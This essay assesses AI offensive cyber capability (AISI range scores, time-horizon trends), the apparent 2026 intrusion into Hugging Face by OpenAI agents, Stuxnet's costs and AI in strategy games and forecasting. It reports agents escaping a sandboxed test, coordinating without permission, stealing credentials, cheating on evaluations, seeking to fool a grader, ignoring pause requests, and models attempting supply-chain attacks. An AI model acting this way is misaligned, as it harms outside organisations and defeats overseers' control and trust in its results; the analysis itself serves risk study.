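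The task takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The agent must find out what is on the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next, and work out how unfamiliar programs behave. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI lets each agent use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The most recent scores come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with AISI's American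 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Most capable US models, July | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
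| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

On a simulated network, a model with a low success rate can still succeed by retrying. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 tries would cost about $1,000 to $1,900. Against a real company, repeated failures would give defenders many chances to notice the attack.

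AISI's ranges have no defenders or defensive software, agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the database. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it access. It says nobody can yet tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports a similar result from two simulated networks of the kind armed forces use for exercises. The scenarios start after an intruder has got in, and the attacking agent took over both networks when no defender opposed it.

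A second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before really attempting the industrial part. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cheating is another reason to read the scores with some care. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats may be showing hacking skill, but not necessarily the skill the test was meant to measure.

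### The pace of improvement

AISI has too few ranges to measure a trend, so it uses shorter hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long an expert would take. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. At the newer rate the horizon becomes 5.9 times as long in a year, rather than 2.8 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

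It is hard to tell how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are, because the tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit on tokens, and GPT-5.5 completed five. AISI also timed few people on those long tasks, so it relies mostly on guesses about their difficulty. The trend before Mythos is more robust, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

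Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, estimates a slightly slower rate, with a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates are close enough to establish that models are improving very quickly at hacking targets that aren't actively defended. A longer horizon probably also helps against a defended network, but neither group measured that.

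### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, without being told to, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, inside OpenAI's own systems and with reduced safeguards. They got out onto the internet and looked for anything that might help with the test.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

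Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions in a timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions cover about four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. They took a limited amount of private data and some passwords and other credentials.

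Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets or the software it distributes. Many other organisations download these from the site, so an attacker who wanted to do harm might have started by altering them.

Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack before the attacker's owner did. The language models it uses to separate real threats from routine alerts flagged the intrusion. Its staff then had AI agents read through the attackers' log, which took hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried the leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish between a defender studying an attack and someone planning one. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face could run on its own machines.

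Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security team got an alert on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion on the 20th and disclosed the link publicly on the 21st. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that when OpenAI called to ask Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already cancelled them. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings in the weeks before. One of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how far it went.

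The cleanup was fairly conventional. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the attack's weekend timing had hampered its response. OpenAI stopped the tests and restricted access to the research model's weights.

The break-in did not raise any agent's score. Most of the agents taking the test had already found the right answers by cheating days earlier. Many joined the attack because they had read that the scoring system would also check how they got their answers, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

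It also used up some of the agents' methods. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the maker of a software product the agents had exploited inside OpenAI soon released a version whose notes credited OpenAI with reporting eight security flaws. An attacker who wanted to keep those flaws secret would have lost the use of all eight.

The incident provides some of the evidence that the ranges don't. Hugging Face is a working company with monitoring and security staff, and the agents got far into its systems in a few days. It is still much easier to break into than a bank or a military network, partly because its business is to process files that strangers upload. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, but they had agreed not to examine the extent of the break-in, so we have to rely on the two companies' accounts of how far it went.

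### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure the world's most important software. The initiative was meant to give defenders a head start. Just over three weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 could also complete its 32-step attack, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) remarked that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. Some sceptics took the similarity between the models as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. They may be right, but a dangerous ability is no safer when a second company has it too, and the three-week gap matters more to the question of a decisive advantage. As with the attacks on HAWK, neither leader has long to exploit what only its own model can do.

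Open-weight models trail the best closed models by several months. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download them, run them in private and strip out the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on short tasks and a model released almost seven months earlier on the ranges. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

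A gap in months can be converted roughly into a gap in ability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a follower four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the leader's. That is a real advantage, but far from a decisive one. It would become much larger if only the leader's progress sped up.

Kimi K3 then completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Its developer released it on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to complete the exercise. Kimi K3 did far worse at the harder task of writing browser exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The most capable models turned an average of 20 into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 managed none. An attacker relying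 on public models could therefore probably get through a poorly kept office network, but would still lag well behind in writing new exploits for software that a rich company maintains.

The same tools help defenders. If a company's AI finds a flaw in its own product, one patch can protect every customer, whereas an attacker has to keep finding unpatched flaws. A secret stockpile could therefore shrink quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state holds 100 zero-days and that other people find and fix 5% of what remains each year. After a year, the state still has 95. If defenders with good AI find and fix 20% each month instead, it has about 7. The state's own AI might replace them just as fast, and nobody knows which side would be faster. The outcome depends largely on how many serious flaws the world's software contains and whether similar models tend to find the same ones.

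A patch does nothing until somebody installs it. The US National Security Agency reportedly used an exploit for one Windows flaw, called EternalBlue, for more than five years. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used it to disrupt British hospitals and hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. At the end of June, more than three months after the patch, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in the NotPetya attack. The agency's lead had lasted for years, and many targets were still vulnerable long after it ended, but by then America's adversaries were the ones benefiting.

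Faster discovery of vulnerabilities could therefore weaken security before it improves it. A published patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and an attacker with good AI may need only hours to write an exploit, while a hospital may take months to update its machines. An actor that prepared its attacks in advance and used them all at once could do enormous damage before the updates were installed, though it might not gain anything lasting from it.

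### Whether break-ins turn into power

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), written long before AI agents could hack, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that cyberwar by itself can achieve "neither conquest nor, in most cases, coercion". By his reasoning, a country that loses its electricity for a week is poorer and angrier, but it still has its army and territory, and it can repair the grid. The attacker gains only if it exploits the blackout, for example by invading. Gartzke therefore thought cyberwar favours countries that are already strong, since they have the forces to follow up.

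Threats are no easier to use, because a vague warning gives the victim little reason to give in, and the victim can use a detailed one to find and repair the weakness. The Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, which summarizes his argument, says the real issue is whether attackers can turn virtual harm into tangible benefits for themselves, which is the problem of conversion.

Lucas Kello, another scholar of international security, thought this was the wrong standard. *Correspondence*, a later exchange on the subject, quotes him as arguing that cyber weapons widen the range of harm that states can do each other between war and peace. That claim is compatible with Gartzke's, because a state might lose secrets, money and public confidence for years without being conquered. But Gartzke's demanding test is the appropriate one for a decisive strategic advantage.

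Lennart Maschmeyer of ETH Zürich argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations often disappoint because speed, intensity and control work against one another. An intruder needs time to learn an unfamiliar system while staying hidden. Hurrying makes mistakes more likely, and so does attempting a larger effect.

He tested the idea on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, where cyber operations disappointed in both ways. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers after months of preparation, but it was back within about six hours. NotPetya was far more destructive, but it spread well beyond Ukraine, crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and even hit Russian firms.

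Healey (2022) objected that this assessment leaves out several factors that affect how useful cyber operations are. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that states can use these operations in many settings, but that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. If so, they are least suited to winning a decisive advantage, because few goals are more important or urgent.

The events of 2026 are some evidence against the trilemma. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got deep into its systems in days rather than months. The trade-off Maschmeyer describes may hold for an attacker of a given skill, while a much more skilful attacker gets more of all three. Hundreds of agents can explore a network at the same time, and each can learn an unfamiliar program more quickly than a person. The incident provides little evidence about intensity, because the agents were not trying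 to break anything.

The attack fits Maschmeyer's argument about control fairly well, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it. According to OpenAI, the agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests from others to pause. Later, while AISI was comparing seven models on two ranges over 122 runs, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the ranges. In October, AISI published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). It had already found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

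A government that wanted to disable a specific air-defence network on a specific night would not want agents like these. It might get better ones, since the companies have a strong incentive to fix the problem, or it might keep people in charge of every important step and give up much of the speed.

Some of the slowness of cyber operations is organisational. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the delays at US Cyber Command to an organisation built for patient spying, where operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. Faster AI agents would not shorten the wait for approval.

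Gartzke's argument has hardly been tested. The agents made no demands of Hugging Face, and the company recovered within days. Attacks have become cheaper since 2013, but he never claimed that they were too expensive. The best recent example of his view still comes from the war in Ukraine. About an hour before Russia invaded in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the Viasat network, including some used by the Ukrainian army. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. It was quick, damaging and poorly controlled, and the invasion it accompanied failed to take Kyiv.

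The effects of theft last longer than those of disruption, because the victim cannot take back a stolen file. But the most valuable thing to steal may be the weights of a leading AI model, which the leader in AI already has.

The leader might do better to use its hackers to sabotage a rival's AI research. Gartzke's point about temporary harm holds only if a few weeks are worth little without an army ready to use them. If AI advances do speed up further AI research, as in Forethought's toy model, quietly spoiling a rival's training runs for two months could be worth more than blacking out its capital. This would work only if the rival mistook the sabotage for bad luck, because a state that discovered it could disconnect its computers, copy the tactic, or respond with conventional weapons.

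## Stuxnet: a cyber weapon that needed centrifuges

The most famous attempt to make sabotage look like bad luck is Stuxnet, a program that damaged machinery at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. A security company in Belarus found it in the summer of 2010, and its employee Sergey Ulasen announced the discovery on an internet forum on 12 July. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) describes it as the first targeted cyber attack to damage infrastructure of this kind. Most specialists believe the United States and Israel made it together, though neither has admitted it.

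Stuxnet's makers wanted to break centrifuges, so they could not find out whether their attack would succeed by rehearsing it on a spare computer, as hackers who want files or passwords can.

### What broke at Natanz

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift to the wall, leaving the rest a little richer in the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. At Natanz, each cascade had 164. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was a copy of Pakistan's P-1, which came from a Dutch design. The IR-1 was never reliable, and even in normal running as many as one in ten could break in a year.

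Stuxnet took over part of the plant's control system, changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid this from the operators. The control system was not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the program inside, probably unknowingly. The program also spread to many computers in other countries but did them little harm, because it attacked only where it found the equipment it was designed to target.

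The usual estimate that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute inferred the figure from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count the centrifuges. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. Ordinary wear, at 10% a year, would explain at most about 220 breakages in three months.

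The inspectors did not know why Iran had disconnected the machines, and Iran did not have to tell them. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the electrical equipment that Stuxnet checked for. They also considered whether a badly made batch of centrifuges had failed without sabotage, although that would not explain why the machines had lasted so long. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. The figure of 1,000 is a reasonable inference, but nobody outside Iran has counted the broken machines and established what broke them.

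### What happened to Iran's output

The same institute tracked the plant's production in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010), *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) and *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011). The weights below are for low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas the plant produced.

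| Period | Centrifuges enriching | Output per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–November 2009 | 3,936 | 86 kg |
| November 2009–January 2010 | 3,772 | 117 kg |
| February–April 2010 | 3,936 | 120 kg |
| May–early August 2010 | 3,772 | 116 kg |
| August–October 2010 | about 4,800 | 133 kg |
| Year to August 2011 | about 5,860 | about 150 kg |

Iran's output of enriched uranium rose by 36% during the months when the centrifuges seem to have been breaking, probably mainly because the lost machines weren't producing anything. In November 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in the damaged section contained no uranium gas. By January, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades there, while the number enriching uranium stayed the same. The centrifuges that kept working were mostly in an older section and performed better.

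Iran stopped enrichment for several days in November 2010, perhaps to clear Stuxnet from its computers, and had resumed by November 22. The plant then grew but became less efficient. In 2011 it needed about 5,860 centrifuges to produce what 4,820 would have produced a year earlier. Albright and Walrond suggest ageing, poor manufacture and lasting strain from Stuxnet as possible causes, but say the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

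Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to several years. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reported that the inspectors' cameras had filmed workers hauling away crate after crate of broken equipment, but that the plant soon recovered. A later report by the institute, quoted by the newspaper Dawn, said that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium. The nuclear analyst Greg Jones calculated that by May 2011 production was 84% above its 2009 rate.

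By contrast, Lewis (2020), writing in an American intelligence journal, repeats a claim that the operation set Iran back by a year and a half or two years. In January 2011, the retiring head of Israel's foreign intelligence service and the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, both said Iran had been set back several years, though Clinton credited sanctions.

If, without Stuxnet, the 12 idle cascades had enriched uranium for a year as productively as the rest of the plant did that winter, they would have added roughly 730 kilograms. Natanz produced that much in five months at its 2011 rate. Even this estimate may overstate Stuxnet's effect, since those centrifuges may have been idle for other reasons. A two-year delay would therefore have to include more than lost uranium, such as time spent looking for the fault or new centrifuges that Iran put off installing.

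Iran kept enriching uranium anyway. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

### The tests on real machines

Stuxnet's makers had to know what makes an IR-1 centrifuge fail, how long that takes, and how the rest of the plant would react. They also wanted the damage to look like the machine's usual unreliability, so they had to break enough centrifuges to matter, but not so many at once that the Iranians would suspect sabotage. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, concluded that Stuxnet was meant to do its damage slowly.

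The evidence that Stuxnet's makers tested it on real centrifuges comes mainly from the *New York Times*. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) reported that Israel had tried the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's. "To check out the worm, you have to know the machines," an American expert told the paper.

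Learning how the centrifuges worked took luck as well as money. Libya had bought P-1 centrifuges on the black market, and when it gave up its nuclear programme in late 2003, the United States obtained a stock of them and sent it to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. Experts told Broad and colleagues that some went on to Britain, where specialists could not get them to spin properly. Israel reportedly got them working only with great difficulty.

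It is unclear how far to believe this account. The Mail & Guardian's *Israel tested worm linked to Iran's atomic woes* (2011) noted that the New York Times relied on experts it did not identify. One source the newspaper did name, Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's bomb, says in *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* that he sees "a strong Israeli signature" but has "no specific knowledge" of Israel's role. *CNS Expert Cited by NY Times, Others on Israel-Iran Nuclear Rivalry*, published by his employer, the Middlebury Institute, describes the sabotage as speculated upon but not officially confirmed.

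In June 2012 David Sanger, one of the three reporters, published a fuller account, again based largely on unnamed officials. He reported that American laboratories had destroyed P-1 centrifuges in tests, and that officials had laid out the wreckage of one on a table in the White House. The two accounts emphasize different places, and they are not independent because they share a reporter and perhaps some sources. But both involve real centrifuges, and Stuxnet's code closely matches the IR-1. Somebody probably tested Stuxnet on real machines, but it is less certain that the tests took place at Dimona.

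### What such an attack costs

Many people took Stuxnet as a sign that hackers could now threaten even the strongest states. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the facts support the opposite conclusion. He takes on three popular beliefs:

- The internet favours weak states over strong ones. But this attack took spies, engineers and nuclear expertise, and two powerful states apparently used it against a weaker one. Lindsay thinks cyber weapons slightly increase the power of the strong.
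- Attack is getting easier and defence harder. But turning a break-in into physical damage is complicated, and each complication is something that can go wrong for the attacker.
- Anonymity undermines deterrence, because a victim cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify. Lindsay thinks states find cyber attacks most attractive when deterrence is working. An open strike on Natanz could have started a war, so quiet sabotage was a way of doing something less.

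Later events fit the first point fairly well. In August 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran erased data from about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. But the attack targeted software, and the company kept pumping oil.

However, a single operation is weak evidence for a general rule. Langner, quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013), agrees that Stuxnet took a state's resources but doubts that later attackers will always need as much. He estimated that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. If so, a group that did not mind the attack being noticed could do similar damage for much less money.

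In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) argues that the balance should be assessed for a particular attacker and defender, rather than for cyberspace in general. She compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defence to the defender, minus its cost. These costs depend heavily on how well each organisation manages complicated technology. She concludes that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, and that attackers lose much of their advantage when they want precise physical effects.

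But she also estimates that both sides thought the stakes were worth around a hundred times what they spent. If an attack is worth 100 and costs 1, the net value is 99, and doubling the cost only cuts it to 98. The expense therefore limits who can mount such an attack but does little to discourage a government that can afford it. A Belfer Center policy brief similarly argues, against Lindsay, that high costs hold back weak attackers but give the defender no advantage over a strong one. An actor with far better AI would presumably be a strong attacker.

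### Whether a simulation could replace the test hall

An attacker can practise on a copy of a software target, but a physical process also depends on metal, gas, wear and the habits of the people who run it. To practise on that, the attacker has to model the process, obtain the same machines or rebuild the plant.

Some attacks on physical systems avoid most of this work. The hackers who cut off Ukrainian electricity in 2015 mainly needed to operate the grid's own switches, which engineers could soon reset. Breaking a machine is harder, but the damage lasts longer because the machine has to be repaired or replaced. Iran was short of a special steel it needed to build more centrifuges, but the IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that Iran's engineers had designed the plant for quick replacements.

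AI could make the program much cheaper to write without making the test hall any cheaper. A good simulation could make the hall unnecessary, since the physics of spinning cylinders is well understood. Langner gave this idea some support at the end of 2010, when he wrote that analysts could work out the whole attack without going near the control cabinets at Natanz. They chiefly needed "a good understanding of how an IR-1 cascade is organized and operated". But people had gained their understanding of cascades by running them, and it is easier to analyse an attack that has already happened than to design one that will work the first time.

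Albright and colleagues lacked such knowledge. They had another company's analysis of the code, the inspectors' counts and good information about how strong the centrifuges were, but they still could not tell whether each attack would last long enough to destroy the machines, or whether separate safety systems would save them. A faster computer would not have settled this, because they lacked facts about the plant. A simulation that included the wrong safety system would have given a precise but wrong answer.

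Spies might supply the missing facts, and better AI could help them a great deal. An attacker whose agents had stolen the plant's drawings, maintenance logs and sensor readings could check a simulation against thousands of real breakdowns. This is probably the most promising way to do without a test hall. But the records mostly cover centrifuges running as intended, and a saboteur needs to know what happens when they run in ways no operator would choose.

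Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison. The United States has not exploded one since 1992 and relies on simulations to judge whether its warheads still work. It can check those simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, and its laboratories still run experiments on warhead materials. So simulation can replace further tests of a familiar machine, but this example gives little reason to think it could have replaced the first tests.

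The simulation must also be much more accurate if the attacker wants to stay hidden than if they are willing to wreck the machine openly. In 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a real diesel generator in a staged cyber attack to show that it was possible. An attacker can buy common equipment to practise on, but an unusual machine may not be for sale. Nuclear forces are harder still, since an attacker cannot rehearse on a rival's missile submarine.

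## Strategy: games, forecasts and a conquest

Strategy is one of the superpowers on Bostrom's list that need no laboratory, although a general deciding where to attack cannot rehearse on the real enemy. Computers are already far better than people at some kinds of strategy, such as chess. How much we can infer from their success about war and politics depends on how they got their practice.

### Games with exact rules

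In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from nothing but the rules. It used self-play, which means that it played against itself and adjusted as it went. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain the procedure:

1. A neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability p for each legal move, along with a number v for the result it expects, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first these are worthless, because the network starts with random settings.
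2. Before each move, the program looks ahead along 800 lines of play, mostly those that p and v make look promising. The search produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the true result, z.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large. The first part shrinks as v gets closer to the true result, and the second as p gets closer to π.

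The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search found by looking ahead. The next search starts from better predictions and finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours |

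AlphaZero's chess training games averaged about 1,360 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play them all. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six, according to Scientific American.

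Every game AlphaZero played against itself was a valid experiment because DeepMind had given it the exact rules. A checkmate found in a computer also works on a wooden board. AlphaZero didn't need to know anything about its opponents either. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

In practice such programs can have blind spots. In 2023 an amateur Go player beat KataGo, a program trained in much the same way, in 14 games out of 15. He used a trick that another computer program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses.

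DeepMind's lead in chess did not last long. Volunteers rebuilt the method as a free program, Leela Chess Zero, which won a leading computer championship in 2019. Stockfish's developers added a neural network the following year.

### Diplomacy with human players

Self-play works much less well when a player needs allies. Two driving programs that practise only with each other might settle on keeping to the left. They would never crash in practice, but they would be dangerous in France, where people drive on the right. More practice would not help, because it would not show them which side French drivers use. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) makes the same point about language. Programs that learn to communicate only by talking to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

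Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players play European powers on the eve of the First World War. Before each turn they negotiate in private, though nobody has to keep a promise, and then they all move at once. Players usually need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright.

Researchers at Meta had an algorithm that played two-player versions of Diplomacy better than any human. It did badly in games with several people, even without conversation, because it didn't account for what human allies expect. To address this, the researchers built Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They trained it on records of 125,261 games that people played online, including 12.9 million messages.

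Cicero predicts what each player will do by combining two considerations: what people usually do in such a position, and what would pay. It gives each possible action a probability proportional to

τ × exp(Q/λ)

where τ is how often people choose that action, Q is how much it is worth to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habit. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the second is worth one unit more. With λ at 1, the formula gives the second move a probability of 23%. With λ at 0.25, it gives 86%. Cicero's designers used the same method during self-play, so that the program got stronger without drifting away from how people play.

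Cicero then chooses its own moves and the moves it will try to get its partner to make, and a language model writes messages to fit that plan. Filters remove most of the nonsense, along with messages that would give away too much.

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Those 40 games took eight weeks, whereas AlphaZero would have played 40 games of chess in a thirtieth of a second.

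It is less clear that Cicero won by diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 more games with players who knew that some of their opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of them, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled.

The team asked people to record their planned moves before negotiating, so it could see when a conversation changed someone's mind. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21% of the time, while Cicero's succeeded 11% of the time. In separate games between copies of Cicero, starting as the best country instead of a middling one helped 14 times as much as the most useful form of communication. Cicero seems to have won mainly through tactics.

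People also treated Cicero differently once they knew it was a program. They marked 3.7% of all their messages as lies to Cicero and 0.6% as lies to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied more freely to Cicero because they thought a program would not hold a grudge. A model of human behaviour can therefore go out of date as soon as people learn that someone is using it.

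Cicero could learn human habits from records of 125,261 games of Diplomacy, played by thousands of people. A real war such as the First World War happens only once, so no comparable set of records exists for it.

### How far ahead anyone can see

World affairs have no exact rules to practise with, and in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that a brilliant long-range planner would gain much there. They argue that many important outcomes are chaotic, meaning that small, unnoticed causes can grow until they upset the best plan. Past a certain point, thinking harder about the distant future stops helping. AI would still be very useful for short tasks such as writing code or analysing data, but human leaders could use it for those too, so a machine that planned years ahead would have little advantage over a person with good tools.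 Barak and Edelman say they phrased their claims more confidently than they hold them.

The arithmetic of chaos supports them. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every day. An error of size e grows to e × 2^t after t days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. The forecast therefore lasts

t = log₂(E/e) days

Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately divides e by 1,000, which extends the forecast by log₂ 1,000 days, or about ten. Each further ten days requires another thousandfold improvement, and better measurements usually require better instruments or more spies.

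How much this matters depends on how fast the errors grow. If they double every month, the same thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by ten months, which would be useful to any government. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests. They could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors in political forecasts doubled daily, those 240 extra days would require starting information 2^240 times as good. So the errors must grow far more slowly, or ordinary forecasters must make many mistakes unrelated to chaos.

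A good strategist may not need to see far ahead. Sailors cannot predict next week's gusts, but they reach port by correcting their course. An actor whose AI reassessed the situation every hour could gain a lot against a government that meets once a week. Barak and Edelman have a good case against a machine that wins through one deep plan, but a weaker one against a machine that makes thousands of slightly better decisions and revises them quickly.

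### A prediction about forecasting

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought this would hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools. This prediction could be tested against actual events. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest, which could be tested in experiments on people.

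They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that trained people are already close to the limit. Chess is different because people play it far below the best possible standard. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". He distinguishes limits on computation, as in chess, from limits on knowledge, as in medical research. Other tasks, such as writing, have limits of their own.

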